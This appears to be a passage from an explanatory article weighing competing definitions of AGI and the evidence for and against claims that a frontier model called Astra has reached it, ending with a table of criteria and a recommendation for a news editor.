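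Chen and colleagues sort the evidence for the fourth premise into three tiers. The lowest is ordinary conversation that would pass a Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by exchanging text. The middle is expert performance, such as winning gold at a mathematical olympiad, solving PhD-level problems in several fields, and showing competent practical and creative reasoning. The highest is revolutionary scientific discovery. They think frontier models have reached the first two tiers, and don't require the third because hardly any people reach it.

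The Turing test evidence comes from a March 2025 experiment at the same university. Each judge chatted with a person and a machine for five minutes, then had to say which was the person. Judges chose GPT-4.5 over the real person 73% of the time, whereas a perfect imitation would have scored about 50%. However, the researchers had told GPT-4.5 to play a particular kind of person, and without that instruction it scored only 36%. ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s that turns the user's statements into questions, scored 23%. Success in a five-minute chat is therefore weak evidence of intelligence, and the argument depends mostly on the middle tier.

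Later results have strengthened the evidence for the mathematical part of that tier. The AGI Society lists Astra's score as 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems. The evidence for competent practical reasoning is weaker. Astra rarely passed the tax work in DAYJOB, and the models in KellyBench lost money on football bets.

The fifth premise attracted the most objections. Daniel Story, commenting on Daily Nous, pointed out that Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by what humans can do, then dismiss requiring physical skills as biased towards humans. They could reply that "almost all" allows some gaps, and they mention Stephen Hawking, whose intelligence nobody doubted even when he could hardly move. But they would then need a way to decide which gaps matter, and they accept that any exact threshold would be arbitrary.

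They also argue that intelligence doesn't require autonomy. Their example is the Oracle of Delphi, imagined as a system that gives accurate answers but only when asked. It seems right to call such an oracle intelligent, but it would fail the monitoring condition because the editor would always have to ask first.

On slow learning, they compare two chess masters who now play equally well, though one took ten years to reach that level and the other took one. By Chollet's definition, however, the faster learner is more intelligent, and the difference would show as soon as both had to learn a new game. Learning speed should also matter to an editor who needs an agent to monitor an unfamiliar war.

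*Turing cycles* (2026) objects that the article switches from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence" as if they meant the same thing. Many people now expect much more of the second. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google says in Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that people often use "AGI" to mean superintelligence or to ask whether a machine is conscious.

### Easier definitions

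Agüera y Arcas thinks AGI arrived with the first large language models. Like Morris and colleagues, he treats generality and level of ability as separate, so an early chatbot could be general without being very good, whereas a calculator is superhuman at a narrow task. He argues that predicting the next word of any text requires knowledge about almost everything, so learning language leads to other abilities. This is a reasonable use of the word "general", but an editor couldn't rely on an early chatbot's judgement of a ceasefire.

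In early 2026, the investment firm Sequoia defined AGI as "the ability to figure things out", according to Briggs's *Why The Recent Claims Of AGI Fail*. Briggs objects that a line fitted to data points also gives answers for values not in the data, and nobody calls the line intelligent. Sequoia meant more than this, including agents that test hypotheses and change course when they fail. Still, its definition doesn't specify what an agent must figure out or how often it must succeed.

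The consultancy Forrester published its criteria in advance. In August 2025, it said AGI would need to learn for itself, collaborate and build software tools, and would arrive in four stages. It judges that Astra has just reached the first stage, "competent AGI". Astra wrote its own software libraries while playing ARC-AGI-3, which counts as building tools, but it loses what it learned when the session ends. The first stage only requires a system to work effectively in a specific domain under close supervision. A system could do that without being general or autonomous, so Forrester's judgement doesn't help the editor much.

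### Do high scores show generality?

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus replied to the *Nature* article in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*. They argue that Chen and colleagues confuse high test scores with general intelligence. Developers can train models for particular tests, and a model that does well on a test may fail when the situation changes slightly. The three say that AGI originally meant flexible competence in unfamiliar environments, and cite Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's 2007 definition.

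Legg and Hutter's definition is mathematical. The intelligence of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate, V is the reward that the agent can expect to earn in that environment, and K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Simple environments count most. One that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million. An agent needs to do well in very many environments to get a high score, so the formula does capture generality. But nobody can calculate K for every environment, and the formula sets no score at which AGI begins. It can't settle whether current systems have met the original standard.

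The reply also includes an experiment relevant to news work. People and language models rated the reliability of news sources under the same conditions and often agreed. When the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models gave confident ratings even if the text described the matter as uncertain. Quattrociocchi and colleagues conclude that people and models can give the same answers while judging in different ways. GPT-5.5's overconfidence in FutureSim fits this pattern. The best forecasting bots have since almost matched professionals on a score that penalises overconfidence, so developers can evidently correct much of it, at least on well-defined questions.

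Later developments have weakened some of their other points. They wrote that language models struggle with long tasks, but the best agents now run a simulated business for a year without deteriorating, and METR's time horizons have passed 16 hours. They also described models' mathematical successes as mostly a fast search through known techniques. OpenAI has since announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and their description will be much harder to defend if the proof is correct. In September, the AGI Society noted that the proof still needed independent scrutiny and that it came from an internal model, with Astra helping to check it.

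They also doubted that models could handle unfamiliar tasks, a few months before scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from under 1% to 62.7% in the standard harness. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that some researchers attribute Astra's records to heavy prompt optimisation. That might explain part of the 99.9% in the other harness, but it explains the 62.7% less convincingly, because the standard harness treats every developer's model alike. Their complaint about reliability has held up better, since OpenAI's agents still often need human help with longer tasks.

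### Feser's philosophical objection

The philosopher Edward Feser thinks no test result could support the *Nature* argument. In *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence* (2026), he says the definition in the first premise is circular if "cognitive" tasks are those that require intelligence. He also finds it too broad, because an imitation of intelligence could meet it, much as pyrite meets the definition of gold as a yellow metal. In his view, intelligence is essentially the ability to form abstract concepts, combine them into propositions and reason from one proposition to another. He sees skill at maths or science as a result of that ability rather than the ability itself.

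He rejects the third premise with a comparison to stage magic. However good a conjuror's tricks become, we know they aren't real magic because we know they are done by sleight of hand and illusion. Similarly, he says, a computer responds only to the physical form of symbols, not their meaning, so better software improves the simulation without producing understanding. This distinction between syntax and semantics comes from the philosopher John Searle.

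The comparison assumes part of what Feser needs to prove. Everyone agrees that sleight of hand can't produce real magic, but the two sides dispute whether processing symbols can produce understanding. Brain cells also respond to electrical and chemical signals rather than to what the signals mean, yet people understand things. Feser's answer, which he has argued at book length, is that human thought isn't purely physical. Readers who reject that view have less reason to accept his conclusion about machines.

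Tim Maudlin, another philosopher, makes a related objection in the Daily Nous discussion without relying on a theory of the mind. He argues that behaviour alone can't define intelligence, because a large enough table could list a good reply to every possible conversation and pass any typed test without being intelligent. Nobody could build the table, because even conversations of 1,000 characters, with an alphabet of 30, would need about 10^1,477 entries, and the observable universe has only about 10^80 atoms. Maudlin replies that the table's size doesn't matter, since the example only has to show that something could give good answers without being intelligent.

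He does show that, but a real system that answers a huge variety of new questions can't be using such a table, so it must be doing something more efficient. Maudlin thinks we should consider everything we know about how a system works before we call it intelligent, which seems fair. Chen and colleagues could accept this and still argue that the behaviour of current models is good evidence of intelligence.

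### What critics say is missing

Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age he was confident that people would find trivial things an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't (*OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree*, 2026). He is probably right, because frontier models have a long record of odd failures. But one such failure would refute only the claim that Astra matches every human ability. It wouldn't change Brockman's mind, because he already expects AGI to fail at some easy tasks.

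Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, has argued for years that language models can't reach human-level intelligence by learning mainly from text. He thinks an intelligent system needs a model of how the physical world behaves, learned largely by watching it, so that it can predict the results of its actions. In 2025, the best models were barely better than chance at judging whether events in a video were physically possible, which supported his view. Astra's success at ARC-AGI-3 counts somewhat against it, because players must work out by experiment what each action in the games does. But the games take place in small worlds of coloured squares, so the result doesn't show whether a language model could learn to work in a real kitchen.

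Marcus predicts that larger models trained on more data will bring less and less improvement. R&D World reports that he cited GPT-5 as a disappointment in an October 2025 lecture. Results since then have made his prediction harder to defend. Axios reports that Astra came from OpenAI's largest training run so far, and it clearly outperformed earlier models on unfamiliar games, though other changes could explain part of that gain. Marcus also says that models go wrong when a task differs from their training, which fits Opus 5's poor result on a puzzle game that combined rules in an unfamiliar way.

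Two researchers who helped to establish the idea of AGI aren't satisfied either. Joscha Bach told Musser that a truly intelligent system would learn and reason better than people after reading far less than they do. This standard would exclude every human being as well as every current language model. Ben Goertzel has used Astra and finds that it does what he could do himself, faster but without a creative spark. If it can do whatever an experienced AI researcher can do in his own work, that seems to support calling it AGI.

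### Definitions based on work and profit

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI governance at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that this involves a value judgement, because what counts as valuable depends on wages and institutions. The definition favours paid work over things like care and ethical judgement.

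The standard could also move as AI improves. When software takes over a task, its price usually falls, so it makes up less of the economy's value. Clerks once earned a living doing arithmetic, and machines now do nearly all of it for almost nothing. If AI repeatedly took over the best-paid half of human work, people could keep redefining valuable work as whatever remained expensive.

Current systems don't meet the charter's definition on any ordinary reading, partly because much paid work is physical, such as nursing, building and cooking. Even in office work, AI agents get mixed results, and people often have to step in. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has recently called AGI a "very poorly defined" term and an irrelevant marketing term.

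For years, OpenAI and Microsoft had to define AGI because, under their agreement, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved it. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces how the terms changed. According to documents reported in December 2024, OpenAI would achieve AGI when it had systems that could earn its early investors about $100 billion in profits. This was easier to measure than intelligence but had little to do with it, since a company can earn enormous profits from a narrow product.

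Microsoft (2025) announced in October of that year that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. The two companies changed the terms again on 27 April 2026. Microsoft (2026) says it now has a non-exclusive licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032. OpenAI will keep paying it a share of revenue through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress". Willison takes this to mean that the AGI clause is no longer in effect, and no later agreement seems to have restored it. Brockman's claim four months later therefore shouldn't have changed what either company owes or owns, though it may have helped to sell Astra.

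### Definitions for bets and forecasts

People who bet on AGI need criteria that a judge can apply. Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, agreed on ten tasks in a bet about what AI will be able to do by the end of 2027. Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight:

- follow a new film and explain its plot and characters
- do the same with a new novel
- write short biographies without inventing facts
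- learn almost any new video game within hours
- write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language
- write books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize
- write screenplays good enough for an Oscar
- make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize
- translate any written mathematical proof into a form that software can check

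Three of the tasks require work at the level of a major prize, and an AI that did the other seven would still need one of these to reach eight. Hardly anyone could do eight of the tasks, and Forrester complains that several of them describe superintelligence. The bet is still useful because it makes both sides commit to evidence in advance. Astra has made progress on at least two of the tasks, with its ARC-AGI-3 score on small puzzle games and its work on checking the Navier–Stokes proof. To complete those tasks, it would have to handle "almost any" video game and every proof.

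The Forecasting Research Institute gives its expert panel a similarly demanding definition, under which AI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Falling short in one occupation is enough to fail. METR's researchers design tests of AI for a living, and they found none of the models' attempts at designing such tests useful, so current models don't appear to meet the standard.

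Metaculus has two well-known forecasting questions about AGI, each with four criteria that a single system has to meet. The easier question requires the system to pass a Turing test, score 90% on a test of working out what pronouns refer to (such as "it" in "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big"), reach the 75th percentile on the maths section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, and explore every room of the 1984 Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play. Most of this now looks easy, but one system has to do it all, and developers have little reason to test a frontier model on an old Atari game.

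The harder Metaculus question requires a two-hour Turing test with adversarial judges, high scores on exam and programming questions, and a robot that can assemble a detailed model car from instructions. An AI could be an excellent news analyst and still fail to qualify because it can't assemble the car.

### A comparison with historical tests

Four days after Huang's post, the AGI Society published a comparison of Astra's results with tests that researchers have proposed since 1950. It found that no empirical test for AGI is generally accepted. For the Turing test and the Lovelace test, it relied on evidence from earlier GPT models. To pass the Lovelace test, a machine has to create something that its designers can't explain from its design. Other tests on the list require the machine to have a body. In the coffee test, for example, it has to enter an unfamiliar home and make a cup of coffee.

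The comparison also shows why the achievements of different systems shouldn't be combined. If an internal model writes a proof and Astra checks it, only the checking counts as Astra's achievement. Similarly, evidence from GPT-4.5 may not hold for a newer model, which could be better at maths and worse at passing for a person.

The table gives a verdict on each criterion as of December 2026. "Untested" means that nobody appears to have published a suitable test of a current frontier model.

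| Criterion | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts almost any task posed in language | Met | Chatbots could do this by 2023 |
| Passes for human in a five-minute chat | Met in 2025 | GPT-4.5 did so; Astra is untested |
| Breadth and depth, as in *Nature* | Disputed | Strong in maths, weaker in practical work |
| Forrester's "competent AGI" | Barely met | Requires only one domain, under supervision |
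| Runs a briefly successful billion-dollar business | Not met | No known case |
| Does most economically valuable work better than people | Not met | Office agents still need help, and much work is physical |
| Matches the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks | Untested | No standard set of tasks exists |
| Scores 100% on the ten domains | Untested | GPT-5 scored 57% in 2025 |
| Learns any skill as efficiently as a person | Untested | ARC-AGI-3 covers only a narrow range |
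| Does eight of the Marcus and Brundage tasks | Not shown | Partial evidence on a few tasks |
| Beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical job | Not met | Models are still poor at designing AI tests |
| Meets the easier Metaculus criteria | Untested | No single system has a published result on all four |
| Meets the harder Metaculus criteria | Untested | Requires a robot as well as a model |
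| Makes coffee in an unfamiliar home | Untested | Astra has no body |

### Disagreements about facts and about the word

Some of these disputes are about facts and would end if both sides agreed on every test result. Marcus and Brundage will know who won their bet once judges have looked at the ten tasks. Walsh's prediction depends on whether anyone finds the trivial failures he expects, and LeCun's depends on what models trained mainly on text can learn.

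Feser and Chen could agree about everything a system did and still disagree about whether it was intelligent. Agüera y Arcas and the Forecasting Research Institute's experts could also agree on the facts and differ only in what they mean by "AGI". He uses the term for a system that can attempt almost anything, while they use it for one that beats nearly all professionals. Brockman and Walsh disagree about how many failures a system can have and still count as AGI, and probably also about what Astra can do.

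Rebecca Johnson concludes that nobody can say Astra has achieved AGI, because the term has no stable definition. This is a good objection to announcements like Huang's, but people can still choose a definition for a particular purpose and test a system against it.

Several definitions include requirements that are irrelevant to the ceasefire job, such as making coffee, earning $100 billion or deserving an Oscar. The editor also doesn't need to settle whether the system truly understands the word "truce", as long as its judgements remain sound when the facts change in ways nobody planned for. But a system that can attempt every task without necessarily doing it well, or that answers only when asked, would do too little for her.

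The "Competent AGI" standard of Morris and colleagues fits her best. It requires a system to match the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks, which is close to what she would expect of a human colleague. She should test monitoring and autonomy separately, because a competent system might still act only when prompted. She should also require competence in every ability the job depends on, since a system could meet the standard overall and still be very bad at telling a rumour from a confirmed report.
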